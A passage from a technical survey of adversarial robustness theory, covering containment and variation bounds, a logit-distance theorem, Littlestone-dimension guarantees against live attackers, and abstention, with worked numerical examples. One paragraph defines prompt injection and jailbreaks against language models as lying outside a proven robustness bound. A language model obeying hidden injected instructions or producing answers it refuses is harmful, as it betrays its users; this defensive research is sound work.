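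Some errors may be unavoidable even under a single known attack. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, considers classes whose inputs satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, as bell-shaped distributions do. Let σ be the natural noise level of a class and err the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs from that class. Once the attacker can move inputs further than σ·√(2 log(1/err)), the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed a limit that falls quickly as that distance grows.

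At an error rate of 1%, this critical distance is about 3.0σ, and accuracy at 5.0σ is at most about 14%. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the critical distance only to about 5.3σ. This result depends on the data distribution and on the classifier being imperfect, unlike the negative argument, which depends on what the developer does not know about the attack.

### Guarantees by containment

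The simplest guarantee covers new attacks that produce only inputs the training attack could also produce. Let S(x) be the set of altered inputs that the training attack allows for an input x, and T(x) the set that a new attack allows. If T(x) lies inside S(x) for every x, the worst loss over T(x) cannot exceed the worst loss over S(x), so the average loss is no higher under the new attack than under the training attack. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) calls this learning with a foreseen adversary. The guarantee holds for the true worst-case loss, which PGD and similar searches may underestimate.

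A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no input in a specified set changes the model's answer, but the developer has to specify that set first. Locus Lab (2020), a machine-learning research group, observes that defences have been hard to extend beyond ℓp balls and other distance limits, largely because the methods need a well-defined set of alterations.

As Dai and colleagues (2022) describe, Croce and Hein proved that certifying a model against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also certifies it against every other ℓp attack, up to a certain size. That size is the radius of the largest ℓp ball inside the convex hull of the two certified balls, which consists of all their points and all points on straight lines between them.

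In two dimensions, suppose the certificates cover an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6. The largest ℓ2 disc inside their union has a radius of 0.72, and the largest inside their convex hull has a radius of 0.83. Certifying the extra area requires an argument about the classifier. Tramèr and Boneh prove that a linear classifier that resists attacks from each ball separately also resists attacks in the extra area, because its score at a point between two attacks is a weighted average of its scores at those attacks. They also prove that this fails for ℓ∞ changes mixed with rotations and shifts, even if the classifier is linear.

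A bound for language models has the same limitation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on a model's vulnerability that holds only for attacks within a set neighbourhood of the original input. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model processes, and jailbreaks, which get a model to produce answers it should refuse, fall outside that neighbourhood. For these attacks, the paper uses a regression model fitted to data instead of a proof.

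A developer who does not know the attack's strength can sometimes still train against a space that contains the attack. Lechner and colleagues consider families of nested attack spaces, such as ℓ2 balls of every radius. The learner finds the largest space for which some classifier in its class makes no errors on the training data, and trains against that space. They prove that this works if the class has finite VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, and contains a classifier with zero error under the true attack.

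Lechner and colleagues prove that samples alone can be insufficient when there are two nested families instead of one, or when zero error is impossible. In those cases, the best attack strength to train for may depend on the strength the attacker will use. Image classifiers are far from zero error in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on four attacks described earlier, the highest final union accuracy was 41.48%.

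#### Perceptual adversarial training

Containment also suggests training against a space so large that most future attacks will lie inside it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aim for the set of all changes that people cannot see. Since nobody can compute that set, they approximate human perception with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal activations. The network processes both images, and the distance is

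d(a, b) = ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖

where φ collects the activations from all layers after rescaling them. In a study with human participants, this distance correlated well with how visible people found seven types of alteration.

The attack searches for an image with a high loss, subtracting a penalty from the loss if the image's distance from the original exceeds a limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack to create training images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the resulting model had 32.5% union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColor attacks, none of which it had trained on directly. Models trained on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks reached 12.3% and 0.5%, respectively.

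Laidlaw and colleagues describe ℓp and spatial attacks as nearly contained in the perceptual space, so these five attacks were hardly unseen in the sense used here. The method therefore leaves fewer attacks unseen, but a visible patch stuck onto an object can lie outside the space even if people still recognise the object.

The model is also weak within the perceptual space it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues (2022) report that one such model has 9.8% accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack and 27.8% union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor. Even if the perceptual space contained all four attacks and the attack search had found every error, containment would guarantee only 9.8 of those 27.8 percentage points.

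### The variation bound

Dai and colleagues (2022) consider the opposite case, where the new attack space T contains the training space S and more besides. They bound the increase in loss by how much the model's features can vary within T. Let the model first compute features h(x), which a second function g turns into logits. The variation of h over an attack space N is

V(h, N) = average over x of [ maximum over a, b in N(x) of ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ]

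The bound assumes that g and the loss are Lipschitz, which means that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. Call these multiples σ for g and ρ for the loss. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. For each input x, the difference between the worst loss over T and the worst loss over S is at most the largest difference between the loss at some a in T(x) and the loss at some b in S(x).
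2. The loss difference is at most ρ times the distance between the logits at a and b.
3. The logit distance is at most σ times the distance between the features at a and b.
4. Since S lies inside T, both a and b belong to T(x). Their average largest feature distance is therefore at most V(h, T).

Together, these steps give

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where L_T and L_S are the model's average worst-case losses under the two attacks.

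For the two-coordinate classifier, let S contain the known changes to x₁, and let T add changes of up to 1.5 to x₂ in either direction. At (1, 1), the logit can range from −0.5 to 2.5 under T, a variation of 3. The logistic loss, for which ρ = 1, rises from 0.31 to 0.97. This increase of 0.66 is well within the bound, but the developer cannot calculate the variation without knowing the new attack.

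Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter version of the bound, which still requires T. For each altered input in T, it uses the distance to the nearest features that S allows. In the example, this lowers the bound from 3 to 1.5. The bound would be zero if S and T were the same.

### When the training attack limits variation under a new one

To replace the unknown V(h, T), Dai and colleagues introduce an expansion function s. It must satisfy

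s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T)

for every feature extractor h in the class the developer might use. It must also increase with its input, never return less than its input, and approach s(0) = 0 as its input approaches zero. If such a function exists, the increase in loss is at most ρ · σ · s(V(h, S)), and reducing variation under the training attack lowers this limit.

No expansion function exists for a class that includes the two-coordinate classifier. Its variation is 0 under S and 3 under T, so s(0) would have to be both 0 and at least 3. Dai and colleagues give a more general case in which S contains only the unaltered input, so every model has zero variation under S but can have any amount under T. An expansion function can exist if the class is restricted, for example to models with constant features, but those models cannot classify anything.

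Expansion functions exist for linear feature extractors under ℓp attacks. If a linear extractor stretches distances by up to a factor of m, its variation over an ℓ2 ball of radius r is 2rm. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the variation, which gives s(z) = 2z. This argument doesn't apply to the two-coordinate classifier, although it is also linear, because its known attacks never change x₂, while an ℓ2 ball includes changes in every direction.

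The same calculation applies when training uses ℓ2 attacks and the unseen attack is ℓ∞. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, ℓ∞ changes reach about 3.5 times as far in ℓ2 distance as the ℓ2 attack, so adding them to the training space increases a linear extractor's variation by a factor of at most 3.5. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with the same limits, the maximum factor would be about 24. Dai and colleagues prove a similar result for all pairs of ℓp attacks, if the ratio between an extractor's largest and smallest stretching factors has a fixed upper bound.

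They leave open whether expansion functions exist for deep networks. As a test, they measured variation in 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each of two training attacks. A straight line could bound the measured points from above. But a true expansion function has to hold for every network in the class, and finding the line's slope required running the new attack.

They then used fitted lines to predict the cross-entropy loss under new attacks. The table shows some of the results, with and without a training penalty on variation.

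| Training attack | Penalty | New attack | Predicted upper limit on loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | StAdv | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | No | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | No | ℓ2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | ℓ2, 1 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Most of the predictions are far too high, though the penalty brings them closer. In the last two rows, the measured loss is above the supposed upper limit. This can't happen with a valid bound, so the calculation must have underestimated the slope, the variation or the Lipschitz constant. One possible cause is that the search for the largest feature difference is approximate.

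The same paper's formal definition of "unforeseen adversarial generalizability" is also weaker than the name suggests, because it allows a different increase in loss for each new attack, including an infinite increase. A claim that a method has this property is therefore informative only if it includes a finite limit on that increase for the attacks of interest.

### Gains and costs of variation regularization

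Variation regularization multiplies the variation under the training attack by a weight λ and adds the result to the adversarial training loss. It is closely related to the logit penalty in continual robust training, but compares two altered versions of an image with each other instead of comparing one with the original. Dai and colleagues (2025) prove that when both use the logits, the variation is between one and two times the logit penalty.

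The next table shows results from Dai and colleagues (2022), in per cent, first without and then with regularization. An image counts as correct in the StAdv column only if the model resists both StAdv and the training attack. The union covers the training attack, stronger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, StAdv and ReColor.

| Images and network | Training attack | Unaltered | Under training attack | StAdv | Union |
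|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 88.49 → 85.21 | 66.65 → 67.38 | 0.76 → 34.40 | 0.33 → 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 82.83 → 72.91 | 47.47 → 48.84 | 4.38 → 18.62 | 2.48 → 12.59 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 85.93 → 72.73 | 49.86 → 49.94 | 2.28 → 25.33 | 1.10 → 14.72 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 88.94 → 85.22 | 84.99 → 83.08 | 1.27 → 18.04 | 0.00 → 6.80 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 80.56 → 78.01 | 49.63 → 50.80 | 34.27 → 42.37 | 25.68 → 31.82 |
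| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 60.92 → 51.53 | 36.01 → 38.26 | 1.80 → 5.12 | 0.40 → 3.11 |

Union accuracy rose in every row, while accuracy under the training attack changed little. The WideResNet gained 13.6 points of union accuracy but lost 13.2 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Dai and colleagues suggest that regularization smooths the border between classes, which may prevent the model from fitting some images. Most union accuracies on CIFAR-10 are still close to that of random guessing.

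The gains also varied with the new attack. For the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ℓ2 changes of up to 1 fell from 24.94% to 24.38%, while accuracy under StAdv rose by 14 points.

Adding regularization to perceptual adversarial training only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. With a perceptual limit of 0.5, union accuracy over four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.6% to 85.1% and accuracy under ℓ∞ alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. With a limit of 1, union accuracy rose by only one point, but accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%. These results support using regularization in practice, even though nobody has proved its central assumption for deep networks.

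### The logit-distance theorem

The variation bound requires one attack space to contain the other. Dai and colleagues (2025) remove this condition by measuring how far each attack moves the logits from their unaltered values. Let L₁ and L₂ be one model's average losses under two attacks with spaces C₁ and C₂, where L₁ is the larger. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − p,

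L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · average over n images of [ d₁(x) + d₂(x) ] + D

where d₁(x) is the furthest that any input in C₁(x) moves the logits from h(x), and d₂(x) is the same for C₂(x). The theorem assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the logits with constant M₁ and always lies between 0 and M₂. The term D = M₂ · √(log(2/p) / 2n) allows for the difference between a sample of n images and all images.

The proof starts with one image and the two altered versions on which the attacks achieve their highest losses. By the Lipschitz condition, these losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two versions' logits. That distance is at most the sum of the distances from each version's logits to those of the unaltered image, which are at most d₁(x) and d₂(x). Averaging over the sample gives the main term. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the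 true average, adds D.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, had proved the version that compares one attack with unaltered inputs. There, the attacked loss is never below the unaltered loss, so each difference lies between 0 and M₂. With two attacks, either loss can be higher on a given image, so the differences range from −M₂ to M₂, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a D twice as large as the published one. With 10,000 images, M₂ = 1 and p = 0.05, the correction raises D from about 0.014 to 0.027.

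### Where the theorem falls short

The theorem cannot give a numerical guarantee against an unseen attack, because one of its two distances depends on that attack. For the two-coordinate classifier, the known attacks on x₁ have a logit distance of 0 and attack C has a distance of 1.5. Training has already reduced the known distance to its minimum without affecting the distance for C. Dai and colleagues (2025) suggest that regularizing against one attack will make a model more resilient to unforeseen ones. That suggestion assumes that reducing the known distance also reduces the unknown one, which is much like assuming an expansion function.

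Each of the usual losses also meets only one of the theorem's two conditions. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the logits, as Nern and colleagues prove, but it is unbounded because a model can be wrong with ever greater confidence. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is bounded but not Lipschitz. If the correct class is "cat", changing the logits for "cat" and "dog" from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) moves them by only 0.014 but raises the loss from 0 to 1. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number shrinks the movement but not the increase in loss, so no fixed M₁ is large enough.

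Dai and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy is unbounded and note that the 0–1 loss is bounded, but they do not address the jump in the 0–1 loss. A developer could satisfy both conditions by capping cross-entropy at a fixed value. Even without a cap, the cross-entropy of any one ordinary network has some maximum over all images, because pixel values have limits. That maximum may be large. If it were 20, the corrected D for 10,000 images would be about 0.54.

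Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the model was fixed independently of the sample, so a developer can apply the theorem to fresh test images but not directly to the training images on which the penalty reduced the distances.

Finally, the theorem compares two attacks on the same model. To prove that the penalty prevents forgetting, it would have to compare the same attack before and after the model is updated, and Dai and colleagues state that their theory does not cover that comparison.

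### What the theorem still justifies

Nern and colleagues prove a simpler version for a given set of images, which avoids most of these problems when the attack is known. It needs no upper limit on the loss and no D. When it is applied to logits, the average loss under an attack is at most the average loss on unaltered images plus M₁ times the average logit distance. For cross-entropy, M₁ = 2 is large enough.

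A developer can use this to check an old attack after each update. Suppose the average loss on unaltered images is 0.10 and the old attack moves the logits by at most 0.10 on average. The loss under the old attack is then at most 0.30. A wrong answer always has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the error rate is at most 0.30/0.69, or about 43%. This guarantee requires the true maximum logit distances, which an ordinary search may miss.

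Nern and colleagues' bound is valid but loose. They tested it with linear classifiers on six combinations of pretrained features and new image sets. The bound was roughly 12 to 55 times the measured increase in loss when both were scaled in the same way.

They also give a condition for individual images that concerns the predicted label instead of the loss. The label cannot change if an attack moves the logits by less than the gap between the top two, divided by √2. An image with logits (5, 0) therefore keeps its label if the attack moves them by less than about 3.54. In their experiments, every image that met the corresponding condition on features was robust, but many robust images did not meet it. Almost no CIFAR-10 images met it with features from an ImageNet model. The condition would also hold for an unseen attack, but checking it requires knowing how far that attack could move the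 logits.

Measurements support using a logit penalty during training. Dai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ℓ2-trained models on ℓ2 and StAdv attacks for 25 passes, with and without regularization. The sum of the two logit distances rose and fell with the gap between the union loss and the loss on unaltered images. Regularization kept both the sum and the gap lower throughout fine-tuning, although both still grew. The union loss and the loss on unaltered images fell with regularization, but the union loss rose without it. Because the developer already knew both attacks, the experiment supports using the penalty to balance known attacks. Its effect on unseen attacks still has to be measured for each attack.

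## Guarantees when successful attacks are revealed to the defender

The bounds in the previous section apply to a fixed model. A defender who sees which attacks succeed and updates the model each time can obtain a different kind of guarantee. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* studies learners (algorithms that choose a classifier) that are never given a description of the attack space. Instead, a learner can query a perfect attack oracle, run an imperfect attacker that never changes, or face a live attacker who may change at any time. Only live interaction covers attacks that nobody had thought of when training began. All three guarantees depend on a quantity called the Littlestone dimension.

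### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers from which a learner can choose. For problems with two labels, its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The earlier thresholds on a line, which output 1 up to some number t and 0 above it, have VC dimension 1. For any single number, one threshold outputs 1 and another outputs 0, but for two numbers, no threshold outputs 0 on the smaller and 1 on the larger.

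The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make. The opponent prepares a complete tree of inputs that branches on the labels 0 and 1, where every path agrees with some classifier in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. An opponent who follows this tree and always declares the learner's prediction wrong forces one mistake at each level.

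On the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023, thresholds can produce 1,024 labellings. The opponent first presents the number 512, and either label leaves 512 possible labellings. It then keeps presenting the midpoint of the remaining range, which halves the possible labellings each time, so only one is left after ten mistakes. A tree of depth 11 would need 2,048 labellings, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly 10, while the VC dimension is still 1.

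On the interval from 0 to 1, the halving can continue forever because there is always another number between any two. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) point out in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* that an opponent can force endless mistakes even though some threshold fits all the labels.

Nick Littlestone's 1987 Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. It keeps a version space, the set of classifiers that agree with every label so far. For each new input, it divides the version space into the classifiers that output 0 and those that output 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension.

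Each mistake lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one. If both groups still had dimension d, an opponent could join their trees under the current input and force d + 1 mistakes, which contradicts the definition of d. A class is called online learnable if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

### A perfect attack oracle

A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled input. It either confirms that the classifier is right on every allowed alteration of that input or returns an alteration that the classifier gets wrong. The learner also has a random sample of labelled, unaltered training inputs. Its goal is a classifier with low error on new inputs from the same source, even when they are altered in any allowed way.

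The simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses an online learner such as Littlestone's:

1. Take the online learner's current classifier and ask the oracle about each training input in turn.
2. When the oracle returns an altered input, give it to the online learner with the original input's label, and continue with the updated classifier.
3. Stop after a complete pass in which the oracle finds no errors.

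The analysis assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. That classifier labels every altered input correctly, so the online learner makes at most as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension of the class. For thresholds on the grid, at most ten passes find an error, so the algorithm stops after at most eleven passes.

The result carries over to new inputs because at most k training inputs, where k is the Littlestone dimension, determine the final classifier. The others act as a test that it has passed. With m training inputs, the proof gives, with probability at least 1 − p,

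robust error ≤ 2 · (k · log 4 + log(1/p)) / (m − 2k)

With k = 10 and p = 0.05, 3,392 training inputs are enough to bring the robust error down to 1%.

A more elaborate algorithm in the same paper runs CycleRobust on many small subsets of the data and combines the results by majority vote. The number of training inputs it needs depends on the VC dimension and the related dual VC dimension, but not on the Littlestone dimension. However, the number of oracle queries it may need grows exponentially with the VC and dual VC dimensions and in proportion to the Littlestone dimension.

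If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the guarantees are weaker or require more questions. One algorithm guarantees a robust error of at most about twice the best achievable in the class, so if the best is 50%, the bound is about 100% and guarantees nothing useful. Another algorithm comes close to the best achievable error, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of training inputs.

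A perfect oracle is also hard to build. Its developer has to know the attack space, and a complete search of even a simple space is usually infeasible. Perfect oracles for several known attacks can be combined by querying each in turn, but the combined oracle still covers only those attacks.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this limitation matters. Its definition of robustness compares the classifier's answer with the true label of each altered input, which may differ from the original's label. Its oracle searches for misclassified inputs within a fixed distance of each training input. If that distance is even slightly shorter than the attacker's reach, no amount of training data guarantees robustness for every data distribution for many hypothesis classes. The paper also gives algorithms that succeed when the two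 distances are equal.

### Why the Littlestone dimension must be finite

With a perfect oracle, a class is learnable for every attack space exactly when it is online learnable. CycleRobust shows that online learnability is enough. The proof that it is necessary uses a row of n points and only two unaltered inputs, the first point labeled 1 and the last labeled 0.

The attack depends on a secret threshold on this row. It can move the first input to any point up to the threshold, and the last input to any point above it. A classifier is robust only if it gives every point up to the threshold one label and every point above it the other. Even with perfect knowledge of the data, the learner has to find the threshold by querying the oracle, which can return the errors that reveal least. The paper proves that this can take at least ½ · log₂(n − 1) queries, or five on the grid of 1,023 points.

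A class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains threshold-like rows of every finite length, so no number of questions fixed in advance is enough for the learner. This can happen even when the VC dimension is finite, as it is for thresholds between 0 and 1.

### An imperfect attacker that never changes

Procedures such as PGD are not perfect oracles because they sometimes miss errors. The 2021 paper therefore also considers a learner that can run one fixed attacker on its classifiers before release. The attacker may be randomized and may fail, but it must use the same method after release.

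The algorithm tests the current classifier on one fresh training input after another and counts the consecutive attacks that fail. If an attack succeeds, the online learner updates the classifier and the count restarts. The learner outputs the first classifier that withstands enough attacks in a row.

On the grid, surviving 537 attacks in a row is enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% probability. A classifier that the attacker fools more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.46% chance of surviving that many. The online learner produces at most eleven classifiers, so the chance that any classifier this bad survives is less than 5%. The process needs at most 11 × 537 = 5,907 training inputs.

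This argument assumes that the class contains a classifier that this attacker never fools. It needs no description of the attack space, but the guarantee applies only to the attacker used in training, not to one that searches the same space more effectively. The paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for attackers that learn over time or for a whole family of attack procedures.

### Live interaction with an attacker who may change

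In the live setting, the learner has already released a classifier and keeps updating it. In each round:

1. The attacker receives a new random input and its label. The attacker knows the current classifier and may alter the input in any way that the attack space allows.
2. The learner sees only the altered input and predicts its label.
3. The learner finds out the true label and can update the classifier before the next round.

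If some classifier in the class resists every alteration the attacker will ever use, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class. That classifier labels every altered input correctly, so the sequence of inputs and true labels fits the class, and Littlestone's limit applies to every such sequence. The limit therefore holds even if the attacker switches methods at any time, uses attacks that nobody else knows, or waits for years between attempts.

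Suppose the grid has two unaltered inputs, 1 with the label 1 and 1,023 with the label 0. The attacker can move the first anywhere up to 700 and the second anywhere down to 701, so the only robust threshold is 700, but the learner doesn't know this. The two unaltered inputs rule out thresholds 0 and 1,023, which leaves 1,022 candidates. For thresholds, taking a majority vote of the remaining candidates is the same as using the middle one, and this is enough to achieve the bound. The table shows one possible series of attacks.

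| Success | Threshold in use | Attack | Remaining candidates | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1 moved to 513 | 513–1,022 | 510 |
| 2 | 768 | 1,023 moved to 768 | 513–767 | 255 |
| 3 | 640 | 1 moved to 641 | 641–767 | 127 |
| 4 | 704 | 1,023 moved to 704 | 641–703 | 63 |
| 5 | 672 | 1 moved to 673 | 673–703 | 31 |
| 6 | 688 | 1 moved to 689 | 689–703 | 15 |
| 7 | 696 | 1 moved to 697 | 697–703 | 7 |

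The learner then uses 700, and no further attack can succeed. Every successful attack removes at least half of the candidates, because the majority voted for the wrong label. With 1,022 candidates, at most nine attacks can succeed, wherever the robust threshold lies and whatever the attacker tries. The paper's lower bound implies that no learner can guarantee fewer than five successful attacks on this grid, even with perfect knowledge of the unaltered data.

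### Successes that the bound allows

The bound limits the total number of successful attacks, but it does not prevent a new attack from succeeding the first time and can't be used to predict when that will happen.

In the table, moving 1,023 downwards is a new kind of attack in the second round. This attack always failed while the threshold was 512, but the update after the first successful attack raised the threshold to 768. The new attack could then succeed on every copy of 1,023, which is half of all inputs, until the next update. A model can therefore satisfy the bound and still have an error of 50% under an attack it has not yet been trained on.

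The bound of nine successes also requires the defender to update after every success. If 1,000 altered inputs arrive between updates, the attacker can repeat one successful alteration on many of them. Each update still removes at least half of the candidates if any attack succeeded, so the limit rises to 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 successes. Even nine may be too many where a single success causes serious harm.

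The assumption that a robust classifier exists must also hold for future attacks. If the attacker later finds a way to move 1 up to 800, no threshold can classify 750 correctly both when its label is 1 and when its label is 0. The version space is then empty, and the attacker can succeed indefinitely. Attacks that are mutually exclusive in Tramèr and Boneh's sense violate the assumption in the same way.

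For large models, the Littlestone dimension may be useless as a guarantee. A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power of 320 million classifiers, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 320 million. The true value may be much lower, but nobody has a practical way to run Littlestone's algorithm on such a class.

For general classes, the 2021 paper also leaves a wide gap between its upper and lower bounds. If the Littlestone dimension is about one million, the upper bound on the number of successful attacks is one million, while the general lower bound is three.

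### Later results on the open questions

Some later results replace the Littlestone dimension with a smaller quantity by assuming more about the attack. Lechner and colleagues prove that a perfect oracle is enough for any class with finite VC dimension if the attack space belongs to a known nested family. This holds even if no classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

If a perfectly robust classifier exists, the learner can also handle an attack space that belongs to any of a finite number of nested families. With ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, for instance, it trains one classifier for each of the four families and then uses the oracle to choose among them. The learner doesn't need to know the attack's type or strength in advance, but the type must be one of those listed. Without such a list, learning can be impossible even with a perfect oracle. For example, thresholds on the line are unlearnable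 if an attack can move numbers below zero and numbers above zero by two unrelated, unknown distances.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) considers a stronger opponent, who chooses the original inputs and labels as well as the alterations. The learner knows the attack space and sees the original input after each prediction. If some classifier is robust on the whole sequence, the best achievable limit on mistakes equals the depth of a modified Littlestone tree, in which each branching point contains two original inputs that the attack can turn into the same altered input.

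The modified dimension never exceeds the ordinary one, and its size depends on the attack. Suppose an attacker can move a number between 0 and 1 anywhere within its own tenth of the interval. Then only the tenth containing the number matters, and the modified dimension for thresholds is 3, whereas the ordinary one is infinite. If the attacker can instead move every number by up to 0.01, the modified dimension is also infinite. An altered input z could have come from z − 0.01 with the label 1 or from z + 0.01 with the label 0, so the attacker can keep halving the range of thresholds as before.

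Ashkezari also studies a learner that knows only that the attack space is one of N possibilities. The learner runs one expert for each possibility, follows the majority and removes every expert that makes a mistake. When none are left, it restarts with all of them. If L is the modified dimension for the true attack space, the published limit is (L + 1) · log₂ N mistakes. This cannot be quite right, because it gives zero when N is 1. Counting the mistake that removes the last expert before each restart adds at most L, which raises the limit from 12 to 15 for L = 3 and N = 8.

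Ashkezari leaves open what happens when the learner has an oracle but knows nothing about the attack space, or when it never sees the original inputs. For classes with finite Littlestone dimension, the 2021 argument still limits the number of mistakes, because it uses only the altered inputs and their labels, which a robust classifier fits regardless of where the original inputs came from. The difficult cases are therefore classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

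When no classifier is perfectly robust, Ashkezari compares the learner with the best classifier in the class, which is charged an error whenever any allowed alteration would fool it. Over T rounds with a known attack space, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best classifier's error count by at most a constant times √(T · L · log T). This excess becomes small relative to T as T grows, but the learner's total number of mistakes no longer has a fixed limit. If the best classifier is vulnerable on 30% of inputs, attacks on the learner may keep succeeding at about that rate.

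Montasser and colleagues avoid the infinite Littlestone dimension by requiring a safety margin. They compare the learner with a classifier that must correctly label every point within a distance γ of each input it receives. Their algorithm rounds every input to one of a finite set of points and learns only the labels of those points. Under attack, the comparison classifier would need this margin around every altered input, in addition to resisting the attack.

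With thresholds between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.001, 500 points are enough. If some threshold is always right with this margin, a majority vote over the 501 possible labellings makes at most eight mistakes. If no threshold is always right, the bound allows about 269 more mistakes over 10,000 rounds than the best threshold makes under the stricter test. Both bounds grow slowly as the margin shrinks, but neither applies when the margin is zero.

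### Comparison with continual robust training

Continual robust training also responds to new attacks by training on correctly labeled altered inputs, and it assumes that the unaltered inputs keep coming from the same source. Dai and colleagues (2025) give the developer the whole attack space after each discovery, while the live learner may see only one altered input. Even so, the proven limit on the number of successful attacks does not apply to continual robust training, because the method lacks other conditions that the proof needs.

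| Condition | Live learner | Continual robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Version space that excludes every classifier a past success has disproved | One set of weights |
| Robust classifier | Assumed to exist in the class for all future attacks | Not assumed, and none known |
| True labels | After every success against the released model | For the training images |
| Updates | After every success | After the developer discovers an attack |

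The version space prevents repeated mistakes because every remaining classifier is right on every altered input that fooled an earlier one. Fine-tuning does not guarantee this. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the newest attack alone, it learned to resist StAdv alterations but became vulnerable to them again after the ℓ∞ round.

Remembering every past attack perfectly would not be enough to keep the number of successful attacks small. On the grid, suppose a learner always uses the smallest threshold that agrees with every label so far. It starts at 1, and the attacker moves the input 1 to 2. The learner raises the threshold to 2, the attacker moves the input to 3, and so on up to 700. The learner never repeats a mistake, yet the attacker succeeds 699 times. A majority vote limits the attacker to nine successes because each one rules out at least half of the remaining candidates,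 while under the smallest-threshold rule a success may rule out only one. The fine-tuning objective does not ensure that each success rules out a large share of the possible classifiers.

The condition that a robust classifier exists is also doubtful for the networks in these experiments. Even the best network failed on most CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could choose among only four attacks. A better network of the same design may exist, but the live bound requires one that never fails on any attack used against the model.

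Training images come with correct labels, but after deployment someone has to notice that an attack succeeded and then find the correct label. The learner cannot update on an attack that goes undetected, so the attacker can repeat it indefinitely.

The logit-distance theorem of Dai and colleagues cannot fill this gap, because it doesn't address how many attacks succeed over time. The 2021 paper notes a similar gap for ordinary adversarial training. When it appeared, no formal result showed that a model trained on PGD attacks would resist the same attacks on new inputs in the future.

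## Guarantees when the model may refuse to answer

The limit on successful attacks in the live setting depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite even for thresholds between 0 and 1. A model can do better if it may refuse to answer, which researchers call abstention. In the earlier example with inputs at −3 and 3, no threshold was safe against both possible forms of the new attack. A model that outputs 1 up to −2.5, outputs 0 from 2.5 upwards and refuses to answer in between makes no mistakes under either form. The attacker can still move half of the inputs into the gap, where the model refuses to answer.

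A guarantee for a model that may refuse to answer doesn't need a list of attacks. It must limit how often the model answers wrongly and how often it refuses ordinary inputs, since a model that refused everything would never be wrong. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies the idea to imitation learning, argues that any guarantee under arbitrary changes in the data must either assume some structure or let the model sometimes decline to act.

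### Why the model needs to see the test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any test inputs. Its examples include spammers who lay a large coloured rectangle over explicit pictures to get them past a filter, and lung scans showing COVID-19 given to a model trained only on scans from before 2019.

A model that can refuse inputs is still vulnerable if it decides in advance which ones to answer. If it is wrong on just one of those, an attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly and raise the error rate to 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner look at a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to refuse. Thousands of near-copies of one picture stand out in a batch, even if each looks normal alone.

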